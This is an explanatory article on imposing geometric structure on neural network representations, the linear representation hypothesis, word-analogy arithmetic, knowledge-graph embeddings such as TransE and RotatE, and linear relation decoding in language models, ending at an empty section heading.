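# Setting the geometry of learned representations as a training objective, and the linear representation hypothesis

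## What it means to specify the geometry of a representation

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors, at least one per layer, and computes its answer from them. The positions of these vectors are normally a by-product of training. Researchers who specify the geometry of a representation choose part of the arrangement themselves. They may require that pictures of the same animal form one tight cluster, that the step from a singular noun to its plural always point the same way, or that the months of the year sit evenly on a circle. They hope the model will handle unfamiliar inputs better or be easier for people to interpret and correct. Other researchers study networks trained without such requirements to find out whether they already encode concepts in a simple linear way. The claim that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis (LRH).

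### Representations, probes and steering vectors

When a language model processes the word "June", it looks up a list of numbers for the word, and each layer then computes a new list from the previous one and the lists for the surrounding words. Each list is a representation, or activation vector. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and in language models d is usually in the thousands. The geometry of the representations is the distances, angles, directions and shapes that the points for many inputs form together. In this literature, a concept is any property an input can have, such as "red", "French" or "plural".

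Training shapes these vectors indirectly. A loss function scores the network's output. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss has no term for the hidden vectors, which change only because the weights that produce them change. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give an example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. If distinguishing passages about the Golden Gate Bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge helps predict the next word, training will tend to produce different vectors for the two. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, describe this as a process in which "behavior is specified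 and representations follow", and they set out to reverse it.

The simplest tool for examining a representation h is a linear probe. A researcher collects the vectors for many labelled inputs, say French and English sentences, and fits a list of weights w and a constant c so that wᵀh + c is positive for French and negative for English. (wᵀh is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h.) If the formula also works on new sentences, the language can be determined from the representation with a linear rule.

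Researchers use a steering vector v to change a representation h while the model runs. They replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change, and observe the output. A common choice for v is the average representation of the French sentences minus that of the English ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known example in which researchers at Anthropic fixed the strength of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

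Probing and steering support different conclusions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a representation's formation (whether a concept becomes readable from it) from its use (whether later computation depends on it). A probe can succeed on information that doesn't affect the output, so showing use requires an intervention such as steering.

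### Three ways to impose a geometry

Most proposals fit one formula:

L = L_task + λ·L_geo

Here L_task is the usual loss on the network's output, L_geo is a geometric loss on the arrangement of the hidden vectors, and λ sets the weight of L_geo relative to L_task. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A large λ makes the network less accurate wherever accuracy conflicts with the arrangement that L_geo favors.

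Some designers add a loss that rewards a general property of how the vectors are arranged, without specifying where any particular concept should go. Pan and Woodard (2026), in *GeoLAN*, try to spread a language model's vectors evenly in all directions so that they don't crowd into a narrow cone. They scale the vectors to length one, draw 64 random directions for each batch of data, and measure the vectors' variance along each direction. If the vectors were spread perfectly evenly, this variance would be 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the penalty is the squared difference between the measured variance and 1/d. The penalty's weight rises from zero to 0.001 over the first 500 training steps, because a strong constraint early in training can keep the model from learning basic word statistics. A second term discourages attention patterns that collapse onto a single word.

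A fixed target is stricter because the designer chooses the positions in advance. To put the months on a circle, month m gets the target (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12), and L_geo is the average squared distance between the targets and the network's own points in a chosen plane. Todd and colleagues use circular and helical targets and drop L_task, so their loss does not measure whether the model's answers are correct. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) also drops the language-modelling loss, but its geometric loss rewards directions that stay consistent across conditions and does not prescribe positions.

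An architectural constraint needs no λ, because no setting of the weights can violate it. For example, dividing every vector by its length puts them all on a sphere. In a concept bottleneck, the designer gives each named concept its own unit in one layer, and therefore its own coordinate axis, and the prediction depends only on those units. Making each unit respond to its concept still requires training on labelled examples. If the prescribed geometry is wrong for the task, training cannot override it.

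### Four readings of the linear representation hypothesis

A designer who wants a concept to lie along a direction has to decide what that means, and the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) allows several answers. Lee and colleagues trace the current use of the term to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and others described networks as representing features as directions in activation space. By December 2025 they counted 612 papers with the phrase, 447 of them from that year. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these papers do not share one hypothesis. They distinguish several formulations, which reduce to four formulas.

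On the displacement reading, changing a concept always moves the representation by the same vector:

h(queen) − h(king) ≈ h(woman) − h(man) ≈ v

On the readout reading, a linear formula recovers the concept's value y from the representation, which is what a probe tests:

wᵀh + c ≈ y

A further reading describes the whole vector at once. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the LRH in this form, as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

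h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each Wᵢ is the direction for one concept, and xᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. The sum may have more terms than the space has dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a great many can be nearly at right angles. Storing more concepts than dimensions in this way is called superposition. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, the concepts interfere with one another. For example, three concepts can be represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the dot products of h with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first and second are both present at strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.5 for each, half the true strength. Superposition therefore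 works well when few concepts are present at a time.

On the subspace reading, a concept may need several dimensions:

h = h₀ + Uz

Here h₀ is the part of the vector that does not depend on the concept, U is a matrix with k columns, and z holds the concept's k coordinates. If k = 1, the concept varies along a single direction, and if k = 2, its values can lie on a circle, as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes for days of the week.

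The readings overlap enough to be mistaken for one another. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) try to connect them. They give one definition for the vectors of output words and one for the vectors of contexts, relate these to probing and steering, and unify them with the causal inner product, a specially chosen way of measuring angles.

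Yao and colleagues show why some such choice is necessary. Suppose we re-describe a representation by applying an invertible matrix A to every vector h. A displacement v becomes Av, a subspace U becomes AU, and each feature vector Wᵢ becomes AWᵢ, while the strengths xᵢ stay the same. To give the same readings as before, however, a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw, the transposed inverse of A applied to w. The invertible matrices form a group, and a rule for how each one changes an object is a group action, hence the paper's title. Although a computer stores both probes and displacements as d numbers, Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions no rule turns probes into displacements consistently under every A, except the rule that turns them all into zero. Converting between them requires choosing an inner product, which determines which directions count as perpendicular.

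Some published work confuses a vector with the line it spans. Andy Arditi and colleagues estimated a single vector for a chat model's tendency to refuse requests. In one experiment they added the vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In another they removed the activations' component along the vector, which depends only on the line. Both interventions worked, and the paper reports them together as evidence for one refusal direction, although they concern different mathematical objects.

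Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many concepts they cover. The strong form says that every feature a network uses is a direction, so one counterexample would refute it. The weak form says only that some features are. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak form, because a defender can always exclude counterexamples from the "some". They propose fixing the model, the layer, the concept, the data and a tolerated error ε, then counting the concept as linearly represented if some linear readout has an average error of at most ε. An experiment can settle whether this is true, but only for one concept in one layer of one model.

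### Angles that the task leaves open

A designer might need a geometric loss to control the angles between concepts, because networks with different angles can produce the same output. Suppose a layer represents one concept by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), and the next layer multiplies by a matrix W. Applying the map A that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) leaves the first concept in place and moves the second to (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the distance between them falls from about 1.41 to 1. The inverse map A⁻¹ sends (x, y) to (x − y, y). If the next layer uses WA⁻¹ in place of W, its output for any original representation h is WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, so a loss that depends only on the output has the same value for both networks.

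The example also shows that a concept's probe and its displacement can differ. Before the change, both are (1, 0) for the first concept. Afterwards the displacement is still (1, 0), but the probe has to be (1, −1), because it must give 1 on the first concept and 0 on the second. Someone who steered with the probe would add (1, −1), which becomes (2, −1) when the next layer undoes the change. The first concept would then increase by twice the intended amount, and the second would decrease by 1.

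*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the general case for networks of two linear layers. Replacing the first layer's weights W₁ with QW₁ and the second's W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, does not change the output. This leaves so much freedom that Braun, Grant and Saxe could arrange the hidden vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task.

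So if training settles on particular angles, something other than the task loss must favour them. One candidate is weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the two-concept example, if both layers start as the identity matrix, their squared weights sum to 4 before the change and 6 after it, so weight decay favours keeping the concepts at right angles. Braun and colleagues prove that minimising the size of the weights fixes the arrangement of a two-layer linear network's hidden representations up to rotation and reflection. Ordinary training may therefore already favour certain geometries without anyone having specified them.

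The two networks in the example agree on every possible input, so the change of angle does not by itself improve generalisation. A geometric loss can improve generalisation only by leading training to a different function. This is possible because networks that agree on every input can still respond differently to training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives a case from attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between words. Scaling one set of weights up and a partner set down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, but the gradients, the quantities that steer training, shrink for the first set and grow for the second.

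In the audit by Yao and colleagues, the properties that survive any invertible linear map include the number of dimensions a set of vectors spans and whether one subspace lies inside another. Constant displacements also stay constant, and linearly readable concepts stay linearly readable. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, with or without a shift, preserve angles, cosines and the ranking of directions by how much the data vary along them. Uniform scaling still changes distances and the size of a steering push.

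### Where a transformer allows such changes

A real language model has more of this freedom in some parts than in others. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each word has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. An attention head multiplies this vector by separate matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key determines how much of the other word's value the head passes on to the first. Feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, process each word separately.

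Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, catalogue the changes that neighbouring weights can undo. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, does this in detail for the residual stream. Which changes can be undone there depends on the normalisation step, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer. LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean, while the newer RMSNorm does not. Both usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. The table combines their findings with those of Yao and colleagues and *Same Function, Different Gradients*.

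| Place in the transformer | Changes that other weights can undo | Do angles survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Queries and keys with rotary position embedding | A separate rotation and scaling for each pair of coordinates | No |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Feed-forward units, GELU type | Reordering | Yes |
| Feed-forward units, SwiGLU type | Separate rescaling of each unit | No |
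| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Reordering, and one sign flip for all coordinates | Yes |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with distinct gains | Reordering, and a sign flip for any coordinate | Yes |
| Residual stream, gains merged into nearby weights | Any rotation or reflection | Yes |

Rotary position embedding, common in current models, marks a word's place in the text by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates. This leaves fewer ways to change those coordinates without changing the model's output, but Yao and colleagues show that cosines between keys are still not meaningful. Todd and colleagues apply their geometric loss in the residual stream, where the shear from the two-concept example is not an exact symmetry. A loss on angles there therefore requires more than describing the same model differently.

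The final step, from the last vector to the probabilities of the next word, constrains the geometry less. The probabilities depend only on the dot products of a context vector with the word vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can therefore apply any invertible matrix to the word vectors and compensate in the context vectors without changing the probabilities. Because the probabilities don't determine an inner product for this step, the analyst chooses one.

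One can object that training yields one particular network, and its angles are facts about that network even if others with different angles could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want evidence that the angles recur across training runs before anyone attributes them to more than a single run. The objection carries more weight when the geometry is imposed. A designer who puts "plural" on a chosen axis knows why it is there and does not need to argue that it would be there in every network. It remains open whether the placement has any useful effect.

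### Measuring the two claimed benefits

To measure generalisation, a researcher tests the model on inputs that differ from the training data in a known way. Todd and colleagues use questions such as "Which month comes four months after June?" They number the months, train on questions where the starting month and the offset add up to at most 24, and test on sums up to 96. To test compositional generalisation, the researcher withholds some combinations from training. For example, the model is trained on red squares and blue circles, then tested on red circles. In a related test, the researcher fits a probe under one condition, such as one style of drawing, and applies it under another.

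A model trained towards a specified geometry has to be compared with one trained on the same data using only L_task. A scrambled target is a useful second control. It places the same values on the same shape but in the wrong order, so the network is similarly constrained without the meaningful structure. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), which trains models towards a helix of numbers, includes a shuffled helix for this purpose. If the scrambled target helps just as much, the benefit cannot be attributed to the specified geometry.

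Interpretability is harder to pin down. Probe accuracy is the usual measure, and Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why it is weak. Given enough random features of an input, a linear formula can recover almost any smooth property of it. In their simulation, a network with random, untrained weights passed the probe test almost perfectly once it was about 100 units wide. They therefore also run the prediction backwards and measure how much of the variation in the representation is a linear function of the known factors:

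R²_rev = 1 − (variance left unexplained by the factors) / (total variance)

The random network scored about 0.2 on this measure, and a network trained with weight decay scored 0.99. Another of their measures, spectral concentration, tests whether the directions along which the representation varies most are linear in the factors. Both measures give a low score to even a faithfully represented concept if it lies along a curve, such as a circle or helix.

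Testing an imposed geometry also risks circularity. If the loss rewarded the network for placing "plural" on a certain axis, finding it there shows little more than that the optimiser worked. Interventions are more informative. The researcher moves a representation along the chosen axis and checks that the output changes from singular to plural while tense, topic and language stay the same. Pan and Woodard propose combining such interventions with measures of how few components a probe needs to recover a concept and how stable the representation is under small changes to the input. All of these are proxies. A direct test would give people the model and its labelled axes, and count how often they predict or fix its mistakes.

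## Relations as vector arithmetic, from word analogies to knowledge graphs and language models

The displacement reading of the LRH, on which changing a concept always moves a representation by the same vector, is older than large language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig examined the word vectors of a recurrent network that they had trained only to predict the next word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result very close to the vector for "queen", although nothing in the loss rewarded this. The same arithmetic correctly answered almost 40% of their questions about grammatical analogies, such as singular to plural.

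Later researchers traced the vector arithmetic to the statistics of text. Others made such vector relations a training objective, requiring a chosen geometry to represent the facts in a database. Their results are an early test of what happens when the imposed geometry does not fit the relation.

### Why king − man + woman lands near queen

Word2vec and GloVe, the programs that made word vectors popular, learn from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear within a few positions of each other. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

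PMI(w, χ) = log [P(w, χ) / (P(w) P(χ))] = log [P(χ | w) / P(χ)]

Here P(χ | w) is the probability of finding the word χ near the word w. PMI is zero if the presence of w doesn't change the probability of χ, and positive if it makes χ more likely.

Word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, a word vector v and a context vector c. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that, with enough dimensions, its main training method reaches its optimum when

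v_w · c_χ = PMI(w, χ) − log k

where k is a setting of the training program. The analogy follows in a few lines. Take the vector that should be zero if the analogy is exact, and multiply it by the context vector of any word χ:

(v_king − v_man + v_woman − v_queen) · c_χ = log [P(χ | king) P(χ | woman) / (P(χ | man) P(χ | queen))]

The terms log k and P(χ) cancel, because each appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. The right-hand side is zero exactly when

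P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen) = P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman)

If these ratios are equal for every χ, the vector on the left is at right angles to every context vector. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the vector on the left must be zero, so king − man + woman equals queen.

The condition is plausible for many context words. "He" might be four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and also four times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Throne" is much more common near the royal words, but both ratios are 1 if it is equally common near "king" and "queen" and equally rare near "man" and "woman". The condition fails for "guitar", which appears more often near "queen" because Queen is also a rock band.

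Real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions, far fewer than the number of context words, so their dot products only approximate PMI. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the analogy for such embeddings with explicit error terms. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst give a condition that involves only the four words. They define a shifted score, csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y), which under their assumptions determines the distance between two word vectors. For the analogy to hold, king and queen must have the same score as man and woman, king and man must have the same score as queen and woman, and the four word vectors must lie in one plane. The equal scores correspond to the equal opposite sides of a parallelogram.

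In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues offered an explanation for why text has equal ratios in the first place. They modelled writing as a random walk through a space of meanings, in which a word is more likely the closer its vector is to the current position. Under this model, if the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, their dot products approximate PMI. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that an even spread would give the PMI matrix d equal eigenvalues, one for each dimension. (An eigenvalue measures how much of the matrix one independent direction accounts for.) In Wikipedia text the eigenvalues differ widely, and earlier work had found that the directions with the largest eigenvalues already separate meanings.

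Korchinski and colleagues start from attributes instead. Each word is a list of d attributes, such as female or royal, and each attribute αₖ is +1 or −1. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values of an attribute are equally common, two words co-occur more often by a factor 1 + sₖ if they agree on attribute k, and less often by a factor 1 − sₖ if they differ. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

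PMI(i, j) = constant + Σₖ γₖ αₖ(i) αₖ(j), with γₖ = ½ log [(1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)]

Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors whose k-th coordinates are √γₖ αₖ(i) and √γₖ αₖ(j). Changing a word from male to female therefore adds 2√γₖ to one coordinate, whatever the word's other attributes are, so the displacement reading follows from an assumption about text.

Without the logarithm, the matrix also contains directions for products of attributes, such as female-and-royal, and the analogies no longer hold in an embedding with enough dimensions to include them. Korchinski and colleagues checked this using Wikipedia text and 19,544 analogy questions from a standard test set. Embeddings built from the logarithm were more accurate than those built from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

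The model also explains a puzzling earlier finding that analogies still work when researchers delete every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on Wikipedia data and lost little accuracy. With d attributes there are 2ᵈ possible words and 2ᵈ × 2ᵈ entries in the co-occurrence matrix, and the deleted pairs account for only 2ᵈ of those entries, so "queen" gets its position mostly from its co-occurrence with all the other words. In simulations, analogies also held when the researchers added noise and kept only 15% of the possible words. The model does not cover words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form hierarchies. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) derives linear concept structure for language models from next-token prediction.

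### What the analogy scores measure

The usual analogy test removes "king", "man" and "woman" from the list of candidates before finding the word nearest to king − man + woman. Without this exclusion, the nearest word is usually one of the three words in the question, often "king" itself. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 how much the scores depend on the exclusion, and Anna Rogers, Aleksandr Drozd and Bofang Li extended the criticism in 2017.

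For example, suppose the step from "man" to "woman" has length 0.8 and "king" is 2 away from "queen". Adding the step to "king" gives a point 0.8 from "king" and at least 1.2 from "queen", so "king" is nearer whatever the step's direction. Once the test excludes "king", "queen" can be chosen merely because it is the nearest neighbour of "king". Linzen therefore compared the analogy method with a baseline that ignores "man" and "woman" and returns the nearest neighbour of "king". The baseline did well on some categories, including plurals. Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when the two words of a pair were not already similar.

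A high score under the usual rules is therefore weak evidence of a constant displacement. A stricter test compares the offsets themselves. If king→queen, man→woman and actor→actress are parallel and about equally long, and offsets between randomly matched words are not, the displacement interpretation is correct for that set of pairs. The exclusion rule does not affect the derivation from PMI, because that derivation is also about the offsets. It also does not obviously affect the comparison by Korchinski and colleagues, whose accuracy formula picks the nearest word in the entire vocabulary, with no stated exclusions.

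### Relations as a training objective

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples (h, r, t), made up of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Rome, capital of, Italy). Such graphs are incomplete, and a program that places the entities well can suggest missing facts. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed *linear relational embedding* for this kind of problem in 2000. Every entity gets a vector and every relation gets a matrix W_r, and the program trains both so that W_r h lands on t. For each known triple it minimises

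−log [exp(−‖W_r h − t‖²) / Σₑ exp(−‖W_r h − e‖²)]

where the sum runs over all entities e. The numerator pulls W_r h towards the right answer. Without the denominator, the program could reach a perfect score by placing every entity at the origin. In the terms used for geometric losses, L_task and L_geo are the same thing here, because an entity's position is the model's only means of answering.

TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, represents each relation as a single vector instead of a matrix. For a true triple of head entity h, relation r and tail entity t, the vectors should satisfy h + r ≈ t. This turns the word analogy into a rule, so adding the same "capital of" vector should lead from Rome to Italy and from Paris to France. Using a vector also saves memory, because with 200 dimensions a relation needs 200 numbers instead of 40,000.

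TransE trains on comparisons. For each true triple, the program makes a false one by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity, and computes

L = max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

Here d is the distance between two points, the primes mark the false triple, and γ is a margin. If γ = 1 and the true triple has distance 0.4, a false triple at distance 0.9 gives a loss of 0.5, and training widens the gap between the two distances. A false triple at distance 1.6 gives a loss of zero. The program also keeps every entity vector at length one, because training could otherwise satisfy the margin by making all the vectors longer.

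A translation cannot represent every kind of relation. "Married to" holds in both directions, so a translation r between spouses h and t must satisfy both h + r = t and t + r = h. Adding the two equations gives h + t + 2r = h + t, so r = 0. The first equation then gives h = t, which means the two spouses are at the same point. Allowing each equation to be off by a distance of up to ε doesn't help much, because r then has length at most ε and the spouses are at most ε apart.

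One-to-many relations fail differently. If France contains both Paris and Lyon, then h + r must equal both t₁ (Paris) and t₂ (Lyon), so t₁ = t₂. If each equation can be off by up to ε, the cities can be at most 2ε apart. This damages other relations, because a model that puts Paris and Lyon at the same point gives them equal scores as the capital of France. In practice, TransE avoids a complete collapse because its loss compares the scores of true and false triples and does not require the equations to hold exactly.

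RotatE, published by Zhiqing Sun and colleagues in 2019, repairs the symmetric case by turning the head instead of shifting it. Each entity is a list of complex numbers, which one can picture as points in a series of planes. Each relation is a list of angles θᵢ, and a true triple should satisfy

tᵢ = hᵢ · e^(iθᵢ)

in every plane, where the i in the exponent is the imaginary unit. If the relation is symmetric, applying the rotation twice must bring h back to where it began, so every θᵢ is 0 or 180 degrees. A half turn does this while leaving the spouses at different points. The inverse of a relation is the opposite rotation, and applying two relations in turn adds their angles.

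One-to-many relations remain a problem because a rotation, like a translation, gives only one output for each input. The table shows which patterns each form can satisfy exactly while keeping the entities distinct.

| Form of the relation | Symmetric ("married to") | Many-to-one ("born in") | One-to-many ("contains") | Order of two relations can matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, t = h + r (TransE) | No | No | No | No |
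| Rotation, tᵢ = hᵢ·e^(iθᵢ) (RotatE) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Matrix, t = Wh (linear relational embedding) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A matrix can map many people to one birthplace because it can flatten the directions in which they differ. Translations and rotations are reversible, so they would have to put all those people at one point. Translations and rotations also give the same result in either order, but order matters for family relations, since the mother of someone's father is not the father of their mother.

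Models score worse on benchmarks when the form they use for relations doesn't suit the graph. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank over all test questions, where rank is the position of the correct entity in the model's list. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, Sun and colleagues reported 0.476 for RotatE and 0.226 for TransE. That graph has many symmetric links, such as the one between "sell" and "sale". On FB15k-237, a graph of general facts in which symmetric relations play a smaller part, the gap was much narrower, 0.338 against 0.294, as one would expect from the algebra.

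Later models have surpassed these scores, and better training accounts for part of the differences between the early models. In 2020 Daniel Ruffinelli, Samuel Broscheit and Rainer Gemulla retrained several older models with the same careful tuning. TransE rose to about 0.31 on FB15k-237. RESCAL, a 2011 model that uses one matrix per relation, reached about 0.36, passing RotatE's published score. RESCAL scores a triple by the product hᵀW_r t and does not require W_r h to match t. Many different tails can get the same high score, so a one-to-many relation does not force their vectors together. A year later came NBFNet, a neural network that examines the paths between two entities in the graph and does not give each entity a fixed position. It scored 0.415 on FB15k-237 and 0.551 on WN18RR.

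### Decoding relations from a language model

Language models are not trained on triples, and nothing in their loss makes a relation linear. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) investigated whether these models nonetheless retrieve facts in roughly the way Paccanaro and Hinton had prescribed. Most of their experiments used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021.

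Consider the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the representation of "Miles Davis" at some middle layer, read at the last token of the name (a token is a word or piece of a word). Let o be the final representation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute o from s by a complicated nonlinear function F. Hernandez and colleagues approximate F with an affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant vector. They get the matrix from the Jacobian J, a table of how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. Near a particular subject s₀,

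F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

They compute J and the bracketed constant for eight example subjects, each time placing the other seven examples in the prompt to make the relation clear. The averages are W and b. The resulting map changes its output too little from one subject to another, partly because normalisation layers rescale the vectors, so they multiply W by a constant β, chosen once for each model:

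o ≈ βWs + b

They tested the map by applying it to new subjects and decoding the output into a word. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which this word matches the model's own prediction. The tests used 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, commonsense associations, word forms and stereotypes. For 48% of the relations, the map recovered the model's answer for most subjects. Because the evaluation included only examples that the model answered correctly, which for GPT-J was 4,652 of the 9,696 in the factual category, this figure describes how the model retrieves what it knows.

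Simpler maps did worse, including the pure translation s + b, the counterpart of TransE. One possible reason comes from the algebra of knowledge graphs. A translation cannot map distinct inputs to the same output, but many relations in the test are many-to-one. For example, hundreds of athletes share a handful of sports. However, the test does not isolate this cause.

Linear methods worked poorly for some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies in the test, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of those answers. The relations with the worst results tended to have people or companies as their answers. The team suggests that the range of possible names may be too large for one layer to encode linearly.

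A map that predicts the model's answer need not describe how the model computes it, so the team also edited representations. To make GPT-J associate Miles Davis with the guitar, they take the final vector o′ of a guitarist and run the map backwards:

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

W⁺ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. The edit adds Δs to the representation of "Miles Davis", and the model then continues its computation. *Causality* is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer. Across relations, causality correlated strongly with faithfulness (R = 0.84, with settings chosen to make the edits work best), and it was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations. A map can therefore be good enough to steer the model without reproducing all of its answers.

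The maps can also often show that a model's output contradicts information it still holds. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the same statement. Its top prediction was the true answer in 2% of 11,891 cases, while the relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject (here "England"), gave the true answer in 54%.

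### Does a failed map mean a nonlinear relation?

A low faithfulness score may reflect the Jacobian estimate rather than the model, because the average of eight local slopes need not be the best overall map. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) fit the map directly. They use the definition in *All or None* (2024), which calls a relation linear if a linear function of the representation of a text alone reproduces the model's answer to a question about that text. For instance, they ask a model for the tense of a sentence and record the probabilities it gives to "past", "present" and "future". They train a probe to produce the same probabilities from the representation of the sentence without the question.

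On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, two models from 2024, the probe matched the models' answers well for tense and for whether a statement is true, with F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher out of a maximum of 1. For the language of a sentence, it scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma. The Jacobian method came close to the probe only for truth, so it had missed some linear relations.

This result does not show that a probe could identify companies' chief executives. Valer and colleagues trained each probe on thousands of sentences, and their questions had between two and 20 possible answers. A probe has much less to learn from when nearly every answer is different, as with chief executives. They also did not edit the representations to test whether the models use the directions that the probes found, so their result concerns only readout.

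### Frequency and familiarity

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used training data to investigate why some relations fit a linear map and others do not. They studied GPT-J and two OLMo models from 2024. OLMo's developers publish its training text in the original order. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often the subject and object, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared in the same stretch of text. They then fitted relation maps at eight points during OLMo's training.

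The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred correlated strongly with the causality of its map (r = 0.82), more strongly than the frequency of the subjects or the objects alone. Causality above 0.9 typically appeared once this average reached about 1,000 in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the one-billion-parameter OLMo. It did not matter when in training a relation reached the threshold. Larger models appeared to need fewer co-occurrences, but three models provide only weak evidence of this.

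Accuracy rose along with linearity, which makes the two hard to separate. The clearest exception is the relation between stars and their constellations. Given five examples, the larger OLMo named the constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of edits worked. A star and its constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The model evidently retrieves these facts in a way that a single linear map does not capture.

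Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression to estimate how common an object is in the training data from the quality of the relation maps. They fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. For a regression that used only the model's accuracy and answer probabilities, the figure was 42%. Some errors were large. For Boötes, the constellation of the star Arcturus, the regression estimated 974,550 occurrences, and the true number was 2,817.

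These results are correlations, since nobody in the study changed the frequency of a fact and retrained the model. Frequent facts may also differ from rare ones in other ways. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker link in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the paper measures faithfulness instead of causality and counts co-occurrences in whole documents.

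They propose a different predictor of faithfulness, which is how strongly a subject's representation favours the answer before the relation is specified. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and use Jacobians from that prompt to rank the words the representation favours. This ranking uses no information about the relation. The higher the model's eventual answer ranked, the more faithful the relation's map tended to be, with a correlation of 0.74. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and in three of them the simpler method of decoding the subject's representation directly was at least as good a predictor.

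In OLMo-3-7B, 20 of the 28 relations had a faithfulness above 0.5. Scores ranged from 1.00 for a country's language to 0.05 for a company's chief executive, so the old failure persists in a model from 2025. The high scores should be discounted somewhat, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation on the same subjects that they scored. The usual method also checks only the first token of an answer, and for 54 of 91 people the predicted university was just "University". Two relations about presidents and years at first scored 1.00 because the map and the model both predicted a blank space, and their corrected scores were 0.74 and 0.79.

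### How specific the maps are

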